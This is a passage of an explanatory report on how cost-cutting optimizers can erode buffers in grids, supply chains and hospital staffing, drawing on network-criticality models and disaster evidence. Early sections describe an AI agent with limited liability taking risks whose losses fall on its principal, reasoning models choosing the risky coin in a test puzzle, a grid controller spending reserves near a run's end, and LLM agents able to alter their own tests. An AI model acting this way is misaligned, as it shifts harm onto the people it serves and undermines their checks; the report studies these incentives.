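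The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. But an engineer who knows that one blackout is bad can infer that most blackouts are. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of equally good outcomes, and argue that the requirement may stay just as large if similar outcomes are about equally attainable. They leave more realistic kinds of generalization to later work. They also assume that the designer fixes the objective before the system learns about its environment, and they do not cover the many systems that stop learning before they enter service.

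A stock-control program that can only change order sizes cannot alter its own tests, so the grid example applies more directly to LLM agents with broad access to a utility's software.

Another theorem in the paper, called Goldilocks' Law, shows that limited capability can help. It applies when a system faces an added penalty that grows as it moves away from a harmless starting policy, and when the strength with which it pursues its objective can be varied. Even if the designer can convey very little about what people want, some combination of objective and strength does better than the upper baseline. The only condition is that the best-looking starting policies sometimes differ in how well they really work. The hospital that began with too much slack follows the same pattern, since it would have been better off if the program had stopped at T = 7.1. The theorem proves that a good stopping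 point exists, but it doesn't show how to find it or guarantee a large gain.

### Losses that the agent does not bear

An objective can include a loss and still give it too little weight if the agent stops before the full loss occurs. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) models an agent whose budget rises with its gains and falls with its losses. The agent stops when the budget reaches zero, and any further loss falls on the principal, the person or firm the agent works for. Limited liability gives company shareholders a similar protection, because they can lose only what they invested.

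In one example, an agent has $1 and chooses between two coins in each round. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. With one round left, silver is worth $1 to the agent and gold is worth $4.50 on average, because the agent is equally likely to win $10 or lose the only dollar it has. A principal who must cover the full $10 loss gains nothing on average from gold.

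Over three rounds, the agent's best plan is to start with gold. By its own count, its expected total is then about $6.88, compared with $6.50 if it starts with silver. If the principal has to cover every loss in full, the agent's plan leaves the principal with $1.25 on average, while choosing silver every time would have left $4.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave this puzzle to three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With three rounds to play and plenty of time to reason, all three chose gold. When instructed to keep their reasoning short, they chose silver, as did two models without extended reasoning. The researchers present this as an illustration, not a statistical test. They asked for the highest expected return and stated in the prompt that play would stop if the money ran out. The models that chose gold therefore solved the problem as stated, and the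 result does not show that they would risk a hospital's reserves.

More time can reverse the incentive. With ten rounds, every model chose silver first, because going bankrupt early would mean losing all later winnings. The theory predicts risky choices when the budget is small and the end is near. With a small budget and a distant end, the agent can become more cautious than its principal would like, and with a large budget it picks the option with the highest average return. The theoretical model covers a single resource and an agent that knows all the odds, so it is more a guide to incentives than a forecast of how real systems will behave.

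The same incentive could arise when engineers train a grid controller in a simulator that ends each run at a blackout. The controller loses the reward from the rest of the run, but the simulator does not penalize it for the days of damage that follow. Near the end of a run, the controller has little reward left to lose, so it can improve its expected score by using the last of the operating reserve. A larger penalty for the blackout may not help, because the agent cannot lose more than its remaining budget. For example, in the last round of the coin game, an agent with $1 would choose gold even if losing cost $1,000.

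## Network models: how many small cuts can add up to a collapse

When a hospital gives up its spare beds, neighbouring hospitals may lose beds they were counting on. Factories depend on other factories in the same way, and a late train holds up the next train that needs its crew. In such networks, a cut that does little harm to the organization making it can help push the whole system past a threshold. Physicists and economists have built models of how this could happen, and several of them contain a critical buffer, the buffer size below which local delays or shortages spread through the whole network.

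### How delays build up

Moran, Romeijnders and colleagues (2023), in *Timeliness criticality in complex systems*, model a schedule as a series of steps. Each task has to wait for several tasks from the step before, its predecessors. A train may need a crew from one arriving train and passengers from another. The schedule also contains a time buffer, B, that absorbs part of any delay. A task's delay is then

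delay = (worst delay among its predecessors − B, or zero if that is negative) + fresh delay

The fresh delay is whatever goes wrong at the task itself, such as a stuck door.

Suppose every task picks up a new delay of 3 minutes. If the buffer B is 4 minutes, it absorbs all the delay a task would inherit from the one before, so each task runs 3 minutes late. If B is 2 minutes, the first task runs 3 minutes late and passes on 1 minute, so the second runs 4 minutes late. The delay keeps growing by a minute with each task, and the hundredth runs 102 minutes late.

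The critical buffer in this example equals the fresh delay, 3 minutes. Random delays raise it, because each task inherits the worst delay among its predecessors and not the average one. Moran and colleagues solved the case where fresh delays follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are long. Each task has K predecessors, picked at random from a very large network. The critical buffer Bc, measured in average fresh delays, is the larger solution of

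Bc × e^(1 − Bc) = 1/K

| Predecessors per task (K) | Critical buffer, in average fresh delays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 7.6 |

One way to derive the formula is to follow long delays through a single step. Suppose the chance that a delay exceeds x falls off as e^(−αx), where α measures how quickly long delays become rare. With K predecessors, the chance that the worst delay exceeds a large x is about K times as high. Subtracting the buffer multiplies that chance by e^(−αB), and adding a fresh delay multiplies it by 1/(1 − α). If delays have settled into a stable pattern, the chance must be the same after the step as before it, so K × e^(−αB) = 1 − α. This equation has a solution for α when the buffer is large but none when the buffer is below Bc, in which case delays never settle.

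With five predecessors and an average fresh delay of 3 minutes, the critical buffer is about 12 minutes. With an 11-minute buffer, the average delay would grow by about 1 minute at every step, and with a 9-minute buffer, by about 3 minutes. A program that cut the buffer a minute at a time and kept every cut that caused no lasting trouble would therefore reduce it to the threshold.

When the buffer is just above its critical value, small delays occasionally combine into long spells of lateness, which Moran and colleagues call avalanches. These would give some warning before a collapse. In one simulation with 10,000 tasks per step and seven predecessors for each task, the buffer was less than 0.2 percent above the critical value, and the average delay once stayed above the buffer for 24,582 steps before it came down.

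In the model, every task has the same buffer and nobody can reroute a train. The threshold is also somewhat lower in smaller networks. With five predecessors and 10,000 tasks, it was 3.7 average delays instead of 4.0. Moran and colleagues expect the transition to change in nature if very long fresh delays are more common than the exponential distribution allows. They don't analyze that case, so the formula is of little use for tail events.

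### Stocks that run down together

*Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* (Martin, Moran and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to inventory. Each firm in the model makes one product from several inputs and cannot substitute one input for another, so a car plant that runs out of brakes cannot build cars even if it has every other part. Each firm's productivity varies randomly and independently of the other firms. To protect themselves, firms try to hold enough inputs for a certain number of extra periods.

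When a firm has a bad period, its customers receive less and draw down their stock. If the stock runs out, they produce less too, and their own customers go short. Above a critical level of stock, these shortages stay local and total output fluctuates around a steady level. Below it, a large network eventually collapses, and every firm's output falls to almost nothing.

In the main simulations, a network where each firm uses six inputs and holds 2.6 extra periods of stock collapses only when shocks are so severe that a firm's productivity commonly doubles or halves from one period to the next. Networks whose goods spoil quickly collapse under much smaller shocks. For these networks, Martin and colleagues derive two formulas that show how a cut can mislead the people who make it.

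Under one formula, a network collapses after about 10 periods if shocks are 10 percent larger than it can survive, and after about 100 if they are 1 percent larger. A manager who has cut stock slightly too far may therefore see dozens of good periods and conclude that the cut was safe.

The other gives the stock required, which rises steeply with shock size. If two periods of usable stock are just enough for shocks of a given size, shocks twice as large require four periods, and shocks three times as large require eight. Above a certain shock size, no stock is enough, because building it takes too much of what the economy produces.

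If firms aim to hold very large stocks, their orders can make output swing up and down even without shocks. The model therefore does not support holding as much stock as possible.

Martin and colleagues argue that competition will lead firms to trim their costly stock until the network is close to its threshold. This is the most important step in the argument that optimizers endanger critical systems, but it does not follow from their model. The model has no prices or storage costs, and the firms' stock target stays where the researchers set it.

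*Critical fragility in socio-technical systems* (Moran, Pijpers and colleagues, 2023) describes how this trimming might happen. After a long calm spell, safeguards look unnecessary. A railway whose trains run well may cut its replacement crews, and a firm whose deliveries always arrive may drop its second supplier. Competition makes many firms do this in the same calm years. The economist Hyman Minsky gave a similar explanation of financial crises, in which regulators impose safeguards after a crash and then remove them as memories fade.

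The same article describes what happened on the Dutch railways on 3 February 2012, when overnight winter weather left scattered delays in the early morning. The delays worsened through the day until controllers lost their overview of the trains and a large part of the network shut down. The case shows that scattered delays can grow into a shutdown, but it is weaker evidence about trimming slack, because the article does not measure how much slack the timetable had or establish whether anyone had recently cut it.

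A planner who could see the whole network might stop cutting at a safe distance from the threshold. But firms mostly plan for themselves and their direct suppliers and customers, and know much less about their suppliers' suppliers. An AI system that sets stock for one firm lacks the same information unless other firms share their data.

### Backup suppliers

Redundancy can remove the threshold. Suppose a firm in the inventory model needs K inputs and can buy each from M suppliers, always choosing the one that is doing best. The chance that all M suppliers of an input are having a worse-than-usual period is 1 in 2^M, so on average K/2^M inputs are in this position. The fragile regime disappears when that average is below one, which happens when M exceeds the base-2 logarithm of K. For ten inputs the logarithm is about 3.3, so four suppliers per input are enough. Having fewer backup suppliers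 than this doesn't remove the fragile regime, but it still lets the network survive larger shocks than it could with none.

This finding supports the view that fast response can replace idle stock, but only if shocks hit suppliers independently and firms can switch suppliers immediately. Martin and colleagues call both assumptions unrealistic. Suppliers that use the same forecasting software may run short at the same time, and switching works only if the new supplier has slack.

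Other economists have modelled firms that decide how much to spend on reliable supply. Each firm needs several inputs and has several possible suppliers for each, and it can pay to make its supply relationships less likely to fail. Suppose there are five inputs with four suppliers each. A supplier delivers if its relationship with the buyer works, which has probability x, and if it can itself produce, which has probability r. An input is missing if all four suppliers fail, and a firm produces only if it has all five inputs. In a long supply chain, r must therefore satisfy

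r = (1 − (1 − x × r)⁴)⁵

If relationships work 70 percent of the time, about 93 percent of firms can produce. If they work 68 percent of the time, 86 percent of firms can. At 67 percent, the model's only solution is that no firms can produce.

The theory predicts that firms' own spending decisions can produce a network that easily survives the failure of any one supplier but greatly amplifies a small shock that weakens every relationship at once, such as a slowdown at the ports. This is a mathematical result about idealized firms, not an estimate of how close a real network is to collapse.

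Capponi, Du and Stiglitz find in *Are Supply Networks Efficiently Resilient?* that suppliers can invest too little in resilience, leaving production capacity below the level that would be best for society even under normal market conditions. This happens because a supplier pays for the extra capacity it builds, while much of the benefit goes to firms further down the chain.

### Drifting toward the threshold

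The physicist Per Bak and colleagues proposed an explanation for why a network that could operate far from its threshold would end up close to it. In their theory, called self-organized criticality, a system's ordinary behavior keeps returning it to the edge of instability.

*The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (Bouchaud, 2024) describes a sandpile that grows grain by grain, using R, the average number of further grains that each rolling grain knocks loose. While R is below 1, the average avalanche contains 1/(1 − R) grains, which is 2 grains at R = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. At R = 1, avalanches of every size occur, although most are still small. New grains make the pile steeper and raise R, while a landslide flattens the pile and lowers R. In an economy, cost cutting would act like the new grains, and a crisis followed by new regulation would act like the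 landslide.

In these models, the risk of collapse depends heavily on how much load a failing part passes on. *A Self-Organized Criticality Model of Extreme Events and Cascading Disasters* (Salvaña, Bolingot and Tangonan, 2025) simulated airports that shift their load to other airports when they fail. When a failing airport passed on half its load, no cascade reached more than 16 airports. When it passed on 99 percent, the risk of a system-wide failure was between 33 and 62 percent, depending on the network's layout. At 75 percent, the chance of a large cascade was 2.0 percent in a network divided into loosely linked regions and 6.4 percent in one built around hubs. Dividing the network into regions gave much less protection at 99 percent. Loose links can therefore serve as slack, but only if some of the load can go unserved.

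Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and colleagues built a blackout model that includes the opposing pressures. Demand for electricity grows slowly and brings power lines closer to their limits. When a line fails, its power moves to other lines, which may overload and fail in turn. After a blackout, engineers strengthen the lines involved. The grid settles into a state where growing demand uses up the safety margin about as fast as the upgrades restore it, and blackouts of many sizes occur. Unlike the delay and inventory models, this one includes the process that erodes the margin, though the cause is growing demand rather than a planner cutting costs.

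### Fragile by design

A system can become fragile without drift. Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* describes systems that designers or natural selection have tuned to perform well despite known hazards. These systems withstand those hazards but are extremely sensitive to design flaws and unexpected hazards.

The standard example is a forest manager with a limited length of firebreak, which is land cleared of trees to stop a fire from spreading. *Some results on a class of functional optimization problems* (2018) sets out the calculation. A fire starts in a given place with probability p, and the loss it causes falls as the amount of protection there, S, rises. If the loss is proportional to 1/S^γ, the manager minimizes the expected loss by making S proportional to

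p^(1/(γ + 1))

Suppose doubling the firebreaks halves the loss, so that γ = 1. Protection should then be proportional to the square root of the probability of fire. If fires are 81 times as likely in the north of the forest as in the south, the north should get nine times as much protection, or 90 kilometres of firebreak to the south's 10. A western zone where the manager believes fires never start gets none, so no firebreak would stop a fire that did start there.

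Given those probabilities, the manager has made no mistake, because moving firebreaks to the west would raise the expected loss. The pharmacy's larger stock looked wasteful in the same way once its forecast had improved. A better optimizer would follow the probabilities even more closely, leaving the forest exposed to any error in them.

According to *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011), the two theories also predict different landscapes. An optimized forest has a very uneven pattern of firebreaks, matched to where its planner expects fires, whereas a self-organized forest looks much the same everywhere. For prevention, this means that better estimates of rare hazards would help the forest planner but do little for a railway that keeps cutting crews because its competitors do.

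### When an automated task fails

Tasks can depend on each other, just as firms do. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti model production as a set of weak links, where doing one task extremely well cannot make up for doing another badly. If an automated task fails, the loss can then be far larger than the gain from automating it.

Suppose production takes 100 equally important tasks, each done at a speed of 1, and total output is the harmonic mean of the speeds, an average that slow tasks pull down sharply. If an AI system makes one task infinitely fast, output rises by about 1 percent, because the other 99 tasks are no faster. If the system later breaks down and the task runs at a hundredth of its original speed, output falls to about half of what it was before automation, and if the task stops completely, output falls to zero.

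Keeping a fallback is therefore very valuable in this example. If staff can still do the task by hand at half the original speed, output falls only 1 percent below its level before automation. But a firm that dismisses those staff sees no loss until the system fails. These numbers are only illustrative, and the loss from a failure would be smaller wherever other tasks could partly replace the failed one.

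### Comparisons with data

The models differ in how they explain the move toward fragility, and in whether anyone has compared them with real records.

| Model | What makes the system fragile | Comparison with data |
|---|---|---|
| Delays, Moran and colleagues | Cost cutting, argued but not modelled | Simulated delays on records of real contacts |
| Inventories, Martin and colleagues | Cost cutting, argued but not modelled | None |
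| Blackouts, Dobson and Carreras | Growing demand, included in the model | Sizes of past North American blackouts |
| Designed systems, Carlson and Doyle | Optimization against known hazards, derived | Distribution of forest firebreaks |

Moran and colleagues ran the delay model on records of who met whom in a high school and a workplace, taken every 20 seconds. They treated each meeting as a task and let simulated delays travel with the people. A threshold appeared in both networks, although at smaller buffers than in artificial networks of similar size, so it does not depend on a perfectly regular network. But the delays were simulated, and contacts between people are a poor substitute for supply links between firms. Data on real supply networks are often confidential and usually leave out inventories.

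Airlines provide a closer test of how delays spread. *Systemic delay propagation in the US airport network* (Fleurquin, Ramasco and Eguiluz, 2013) describes a related model that reproduced the delay patterns in US flight records. Connecting crews and passengers were the most important internal cause of spreading delays, and the model showed a real risk of system-wide instability even under normal conditions. This supports the inherited-delay mechanism, but it does not show that airlines had cut their buffers to a threshold.

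Salvaña and colleagues conclude that the US air network is in a self-organized critical state. Their evidence is that the number of airports disrupted follows a power law, a distribution in which very large events are rare but much more common than a bell curve would suggest. The fit is good, but Carlson and Doyle's optimized systems also produce power laws, so the pattern could instead come from careful design against known hazards.

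Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, who helped develop both the delay and the inventory models, calls them toy models in *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) and writes that there is "no smoking gun", meaning no precise prediction from such models that data clearly confirm. The models show that crises can arise within an economy without a large outside shock, but not that real crises arise this way. Bouchaud still thinks the burden of proof should fall on economists who assume that large economies settle quickly into a stable equilibrium. One possible test is to look at how fluctuations behave over time. Near a critical point, they should include occasional extreme swings and stay correlated for long periods, while an economy that is simply chaotic need not show either pattern.

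## Supply chains: evidence from earthquakes, lockdowns and shortages

Simply comparing firms that hold little stock with firms that hold plenty can mislead economists about whether low stock does harm. Firms with plenty of stock may also be richer or better run, and might have come through a bad year well anyway. An earthquake creates a natural experiment because it cuts off some firms' suppliers and spares others' for reasons unrelated to how well the firms are run. Economists can then compare how sales changed in the two groups and attribute the difference to the shock.

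Where the earthquake strikes determines which firms lose a supplier, but managers chose their stock levels beforehand. Comparing firms with large and small stocks therefore exaggerates the benefit of stock if cash-rich firms hold more of it, and understates the benefit if firms hold more because they know their suppliers are unreliable. As a result, natural experiments are better at measuring the damage from a lost supplier than at showing how much of that damage a larger stock would have prevented.

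### Suppliers that are hard to replace

In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) studied 41 US disasters between 1980 and 2013, mostly hurricanes, blizzards and floods, that each did more than $1 billion of damage. They linked suppliers to 2,051 customer firms using US accounting disclosures, in which listed companies must name any customer that provides more than 10 percent of their sales. They excluded pairs with headquarters less than 300 miles apart, since the same disaster might have struck both.

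After a disaster struck a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, from an average of about 10 percent, even though these suppliers accounted for only about 2.5 percent of their customers' production costs. For every $1 of sales that the suppliers lost, their customers lost $2.40. The customers' sales did not later rise above normal to make up for the fall, so they seem to have lost most of those sales for good. Firms that had stopped buying from the supplier, or had not yet started, saw no such fall, which makes a regional slump an unlikely explanation.

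The size of the loss depended on how easily the customer could buy elsewhere. Barrot and Sauvagnat counted a supplier as hard to replace if it made specialized goods, spent heavily on research or held many patents. Losing such a supplier cut the customer's sales growth by 3 to 5 percentage points, while losing one that was easier to replace cut it by at most 2 points, usually too little to distinguish from chance.

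### The 2011 earthquake in Japan

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 set off a tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident. The four worst-affected prefectures produced only 4.6 percent of Japan's output. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) traced the damage using a credit-reporting agency's records of the suppliers and customers of 750,237 firms. They compared firms linked to the disaster area with firms further away in the supply network.

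| Link to a firm in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Its customers | 3.8 |
| Its suppliers | 3.1 |
| Its customers' customers | 2.8 |
| Its suppliers' suppliers | 2.1 |

Firms inside the disaster area grew 3.3 percentage points more slowly than firms elsewhere, and their customers did about as badly. Using a model fitted to the same data, Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster reduced Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points over the following year. The loss in the model is 0.21 points when the disaster area has no supply links to the rest of the country.

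Spare stock could have helped only some of these firms, because it lets a customer keep producing but doesn't replace a supplier's lost buyer. The records do not include stock levels, so Carvalho and colleagues could not test whether customers with larger buffers did better. As the inventory network model predicts, losses reached firms that had never dealt with the disaster area. But the losses shrank with distance along the supply chain, and industrial production returned to its earlier growth rate within a year. This suggests that, if a critical buffer exists, Japan's supply network was above it.

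### French importers in early 2020

The most direct evidence on inventories comes from the weeks when China had locked down and Europe had not. *Supply Shocks in Supply Chains* (Lafrogne-Joussier, Martin and Mejean, 2022) uses monthly customs and tax records for about 30,000 French firms that both imported inputs and exported products. About 45 percent had been buying inputs from China. Between February and June 2020, these firms' exports fell by 5 percent and their domestic sales by 5.5 percent, relative to firms that imported only from other countries. The gap in exports reached 15 percent in April and had closed by June.

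In an earlier version of the study, Martin, Lafrogne-Joussier and Mejean (2021) checked for other explanations. Firms that imported from China had seen no such fall a year earlier, so the fall was not seasonal. Firms that imported from the United States, which the pandemic had not yet disrupted, did no worse than other importers that spring.

The economists then divided the exposed firms by how much stock they held relative to sales. Among the fifth with the most stock for their industry, exports did not fall significantly compared with those of similar firms that had no Chinese suppliers. The other four fifths accounted for all of the average loss. The estimated benefit of high stock was about 5 percent of exports, but the margin of error runs from just above zero to more than 10 percent.

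The stock figures are also rough, because they date from 2018, record stock on a single day at the end of the accounting year, and combine inputs with finished goods. Shipments from China usually slow around the Lunar New Year, so importers may have stocked up just before the lockdown and could have been less prepared for a shock in another season. The disruption was short, too. By 2021, after 18 months of the pandemic, French manufacturers' stocks had fallen to historic lows, and Lafrogne-Joussier and colleagues conclude that such buffers are not enough in a long crisis.

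### The car industry's chip shortage

The chip shortage of 2021 was a long crisis of this kind. In the usual account, given in Motor Finance's *Chip crisis*, carmakers cancelled chip orders at the low point of the pandemic, and makers of personal electronics took their place in the queue. When demand for cars recovered, the carmakers had to wait. According to S&P Global Mobility's *The semiconductor shortage is mostly over for the auto industry* (2023), the time from order to shipment rose from three to four months before the pandemic to a year or longer in 2021 and 2022. A planner or AI inventory system that relied on the old delivery times would have set its buffers for a much shorter wait.

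In March 2021, a fire at a Japanese plant owned by the chipmaker Renesas made the chip shortage worse. Business Today's *Global Chip Shortage Costs Automakers 3.8 Million Units In Production Loses* (2021) reported a May forecast that carmakers would lose production of 3.8 million vehicles that year. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, carmakers ended 2021 nearly 8 million vehicles short of expectations.

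The U.S. Department of Commerce asked companies across the chip supply chain for data in September 2021, and more than 150 replied. It found that the median buyer's stock of chips had fallen from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than 5, while median demand had risen by as much as 17 percent. Most chip plants were running at more than 90 percent of capacity, so they had little room to raise output.

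A larger stock can delay a shortage of this kind, but it cannot prevent one unless supply or demand changes before the stock runs out. If demand rises by 17 percent and supply stays the same, 40 days of stock lasts about eight months, and 80 days lasts about 16. The surge in demand and the lack of spare capacity at chip plants created the shortage, and low stocks brought it to the assembly lines sooner.

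Toyota had prepared for another disaster like the 2011 earthquake, after which it needed six months to get production outside Japan back to normal. Shirouzu reports in *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down* (Reuters, March 2021) that the company estimated the earthquake might affect supplies of more than 1,200 parts and materials, and drew up a list of 500 items that needed a secure supply. It then required suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of chips, depending on how long a new order took to arrive. Toyota's finance chief gave a somewhat lower figure of "one to four months of stocks" for various components, according to The Japan Times (2021).

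In February 2021, Toyota said chip shortages would not seriously disrupt its output and raised its profit forecast by 54 percent. By then, Volkswagen, General Motors, Ford, Honda and Stellantis had slowed or stopped some production.

The protection lasted until August, when Toyota cut its planned September output by 40 percent, or about 360,000 vehicles. Reuters' *Toyota says to slash September output amid chip crunch, Covid resurgence* (2021) described Toyota as the last major carmaker to make such a cut. The Japan Times reported that Toyota built 512,765 vehicles in September, against an initial plan of 900,000.

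It isn't clear when the chip stocks ran out, or whether they ever did, because a plant that still has chips can run out of other parts. Reuters attributed the August cut to both a chip shortage and Covid outbreaks in Asia, which had closed parts factories. In *Changes to Production Plans for September and October 2021* (2021), Toyota announced further cuts and blamed "a shortage of certain parts" caused by the outbreaks in Southeast Asia.

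Toyota's lead of about half a year over its rivals may not have come only from its stock of chips. The company had designed and made some of its own chips for three decades, and Shirouzu's sources thought this expertise was a major reason for its success. Toyota's contracts also gave it priority, so when Harman, a maker of car audio systems and displays, ran short of chips in late 2020, Harman had to serve Toyota first. Some of Toyota's protection may therefore have come from making Harman's other customers wait, and it would not work if every carmaker had the same priority.

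### When one factory or country supplies most of a product

Other shortages have begun without any surge in demand. In September 2024, flooding from Hurricane Helene closed a Baxter factory in North Carolina that made about 60 percent of the intravenous fluids used in the United States. Baxter rationed deliveries, hospitals postponed operations to save fluid, and regulators allowed emergency imports. The shortage resulted mainly from reliance on a single factory, but hospitals also had little time to adjust because they kept small stocks.

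Intravenous fluid is mostly salt water or sugar water, and several companies make it. By Barrot and Sauvagnat's measures it would probably count as an ordinary good that buyers can get elsewhere. But no other manufacturer had enough spare capacity to replace more than half the country's supply at short notice.

Carmakers faced a similar problem in October 2025, during a dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. The Dutch government took control of the company, and China then blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia finished in Chinese plants. The chips were cheap and basic, but carmakers could not quickly test and approve substitutes. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico before the end of the month. The main weakness was again dependence on one source, and the effect was almost immediate because carmakers held little stock.

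The 2025 dispute involved a weakness that the recovery in overall chip supply had not fixed. Two years earlier, S&P Global Mobility had judged, reasonably given chip supply at the time, that the car industry had adapted and was "much less likely to be hit by significant disruption".

### Switching suppliers instead of holding stock

Firms can often cope by buying elsewhere. The small losses that Barrot and Sauvagnat found among buyers of ordinary goods suggest this. So does an earlier version of Carvalho and colleagues' study, which found that firms with trading partners in the area hit by the Japanese earthquake tended to form new trading links afterwards. Inoue, Murase and Todo (2021) simulated lockdowns in a network of 1.6 million Japanese firms and found that how easily firms could replace suppliers in other regions was one of the main influences on a region's losses.

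The French records suggest that switching suppliers after the disruption helped firms more than having several in advance. About 40 percent of the exposed firms already bought each of their main inputs from more than one country, but their exports fell as much as those of the other exposed firms. One likely reason is that many firms without a second source found one after the lockdown began. Exports fell further at the roughly 5 percent of exposed firms that relied on goods for which China provided at least 60 percent of world exports. Lafrogne-Joussier and colleagues add that customs data may be a poor guide to which suppliers could replace one another. When they looked only at standardized goods, they found weak evidence that firms with several sources did better.

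Better information helps companies switch suppliers faster. Alongside its chip stocks, Toyota built a database of its suppliers and their suppliers. Fortune (2021) reports that the database cut the time needed to find the source of a problem from two weeks to 12 hours. Toyota also planned to buy from several suppliers in parallel. The database helped it decide where to look for parts, and the stocks kept its lines running while it looked.

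### What idle stock costs

Most protective stock sits unused for years. In Barrot and Sauvagnat's sample, a disaster had a 1.4 percent chance per quarter of striking at least one of a firm's known suppliers, or about once every 18 years. Their results allow a rough estimate of when a buffer is worth its cost.

Suppose a firm has annual sales of $100 million and production costs of $70 million, and spends 2.5 percent of those costs on a supplier it cannot easily replace. If a disaster at that supplier lowers the firm's sales by 4 percent for three quarters, the firm loses $3 million of sales and about $900,000 of profit. Spread over 18 years, the lost profit is about $50,000 a year. If storage, spoilage and tied-up money cost 20 percent of the stock's value each year, holding one month of parts costs about $29,000 a year, and holding three months costs about $88,000.

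One month of stock is therefore worth holding if it prevents most of the loss, but three months is not. Even one month may be a waste for a part the firm could easily buy elsewhere. The holding cost and profit margin are illustrative, but the example shows why Toyota drew up a list of priority items instead of stocking everything.

The calculation also leaves out losses further down the chain. In Japan, firms that bought from direct customers lost nearly three quarters as much sales growth as the direct customers did. A firm that weighs only its own profits will ignore those losses, and this is the main economic argument for requiring or subsidizing stockpiles.

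### Required and subsidized stockpiles

Toyota's chip rule was a private version of such a policy. The company required its suppliers to hold a stock of chips and helped pay for it by returning part of the price cuts it demands from them each year. The arrangement survived ten years in which the stock was seldom needed, which is when a buffer is most at risk from cost cutting. But one company's experience cannot show how much of the benefit came from the stock.

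Governments have tried similar rules for medicines. Since 2021, France has generally required manufacturers of important medicines to keep at least two months of stock. The country still ran short of amoxicillin, a common antibiotic, in the winter of 2022, when infections and demand rose sharply. The shortage might have been worse without the rule.

The estimate for French importers is the closest we have to a measure of how much extra stock helps, but it may not apply to a legal requirement. Those firms chose their own stock levels, and the ones that held the most may have been those that needed it. A rule would also make firms hold stock they would seldom use. But it would cover firms that had cut their buffers only to match their competitors' costs.

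## Hospitals: evidence from staffing and bed-occupancy studies

Hospitals hold much of their slack as nurses and empty beds, and they record every death, which gives researchers a direct measure of harm. But wards don't run short at random, so the effect of staffing is hard to isolate. Managers send extra nurses to the sickest patients, which can make higher staffing appear to increase deaths. Hospitals with too few nurses may also lack doctors and equipment, so studies can overstate the harm caused by the nursing shortage itself.

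### How a lean roster works

Most acute hospitals in England use the Safer Nursing Care Tool to decide how many nurses each ward should employ. A senior nurse sorts the ward's patients into five levels of need each day, and managers base the number of nurses on the average over 20 days. On busier-than-average days, they borrow ("float") nurses from a ward with a surplus. If no ward has a surplus, they call the hospital's "bank" of people willing to work extra shifts, then an outside agency.

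A hospital that plans to pay for this slack only when it needs it may find that the nurses are not available. Saville, Monks and colleagues (2020), in *Costs and consequences of using average demand to plan baseline nurse staffing*, used records from an English hospital where short-notice requests for temporary staff succeeded between 5 and 45 percent of the time, depending on the hour and the type of staff. They simulated 81 wards in four hospitals, with patient numbers, patient needs and staff sickness varying from shift to shift. The table compares three permanent rosters after managers have moved nurses between wards and called for temporary ones. A shift counts as understaffed if the ward is still more than 15 percent short of the nursing hours its patients need, and each shift is weighted by the number of patients on the ward.

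| Permanent roster covers | Understaffed shifts | Overstaffed shifts | Staff cost per patient per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of average demand | 65% | 1% | £120 |
| Average demand | 32% | 4% | £135 |
| Demand on 90% of days | 21% | 10% | £142 |

The leanest roster saved money mostly because shifts went unfilled. When the simulated hospitals could always find an agency nurse, understaffing under that roster fell to 17 percent, but the cost rose to £145, only £2 less than rostering for average demand. Floating nurses between wards barely helped, because lean wards had almost no nurses to spare. Floated nurses worked 0.2 percent of all hours under the leanest roster and 0.9 percent under the fullest.

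*Beyond ratios* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2021) extended the simulation to deaths and length of stay. Compared with a roster for average demand, the leanest roster cut staff costs by 10.8 percent and raised deaths by 8.3 percent. The fullest roster raised staff costs by 5.5 percent and cut deaths by 4.5 percent. Shorter stays offset much of the extra staff cost, leaving a net cost of £8,653 for each life saved. If the true effect of staffing on deaths is at the weak end of its margin of error, that cost rises to about £27,000.

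These death figures are estimates based on an observational study of one hospital. The simulation also draws each ward's demand independently, so it does not model an epidemic that fills every ward at once. Saville and colleagues expect that shortages would be worse if demand were linked across wards.

Other modellers have judged flexible staffing more favourably. Kortbeek and colleagues called it efficient to roster staff according to hourly forecasts of bed numbers, which supports the view that prediction can replace idle staff. Griffiths and colleagues reply that the gains were mostly modest, and that many such models aim for a set number of nurses per patient or bed without accounting for how much care each patient needs.

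### Nurse workload and surgical deaths

The best-known European evidence comes from *Nurse staffing and education and hospital mortality in nine European countries* (Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, 2014). The study combined the records of 422,730 surgical patients aged 50 or over, from 300 hospitals, with a survey of 26,516 nurses, who reported how many patients and nurses were on their ward during their last shift. Each extra patient per nurse was associated with 7 percent higher odds of dying in hospital within 30 days (95 percent confidence interval 3 to 11 percent). Since 1.3 percent of the patients died, that is about 9 extra deaths per 10,000 patients.

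The result depends on statistical adjustment. Aiken and colleagues found no link between nurses' workload and deaths when they adjusted only for differences between countries. The link appeared when they also adjusted for patients' illnesses, the type of hospital and nurses' education. One would expect this if the best-staffed hospitals treat the sickest patients, but the finding is only as reliable as the adjustment. Crude comparisons between countries don't help establish the link. Spanish nurses had an average of 12.7 patients each and Norwegian nurses 5.2, yet 1.3 percent of patients died in Spain and 1.5 percent in Norway.

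Such comparisons can also produce implausibly large effects. *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*, which covers 183,085 patients in eight Catalan hospitals, reports a 59 percent lower risk of death among patients who had more than 90 percent of the nursing hours they needed. Average coverage was only 65.5 percent, so the difference in staffing was large, but differences between the patients probably explain part of the lower risk.

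### Following the same wards from day to day

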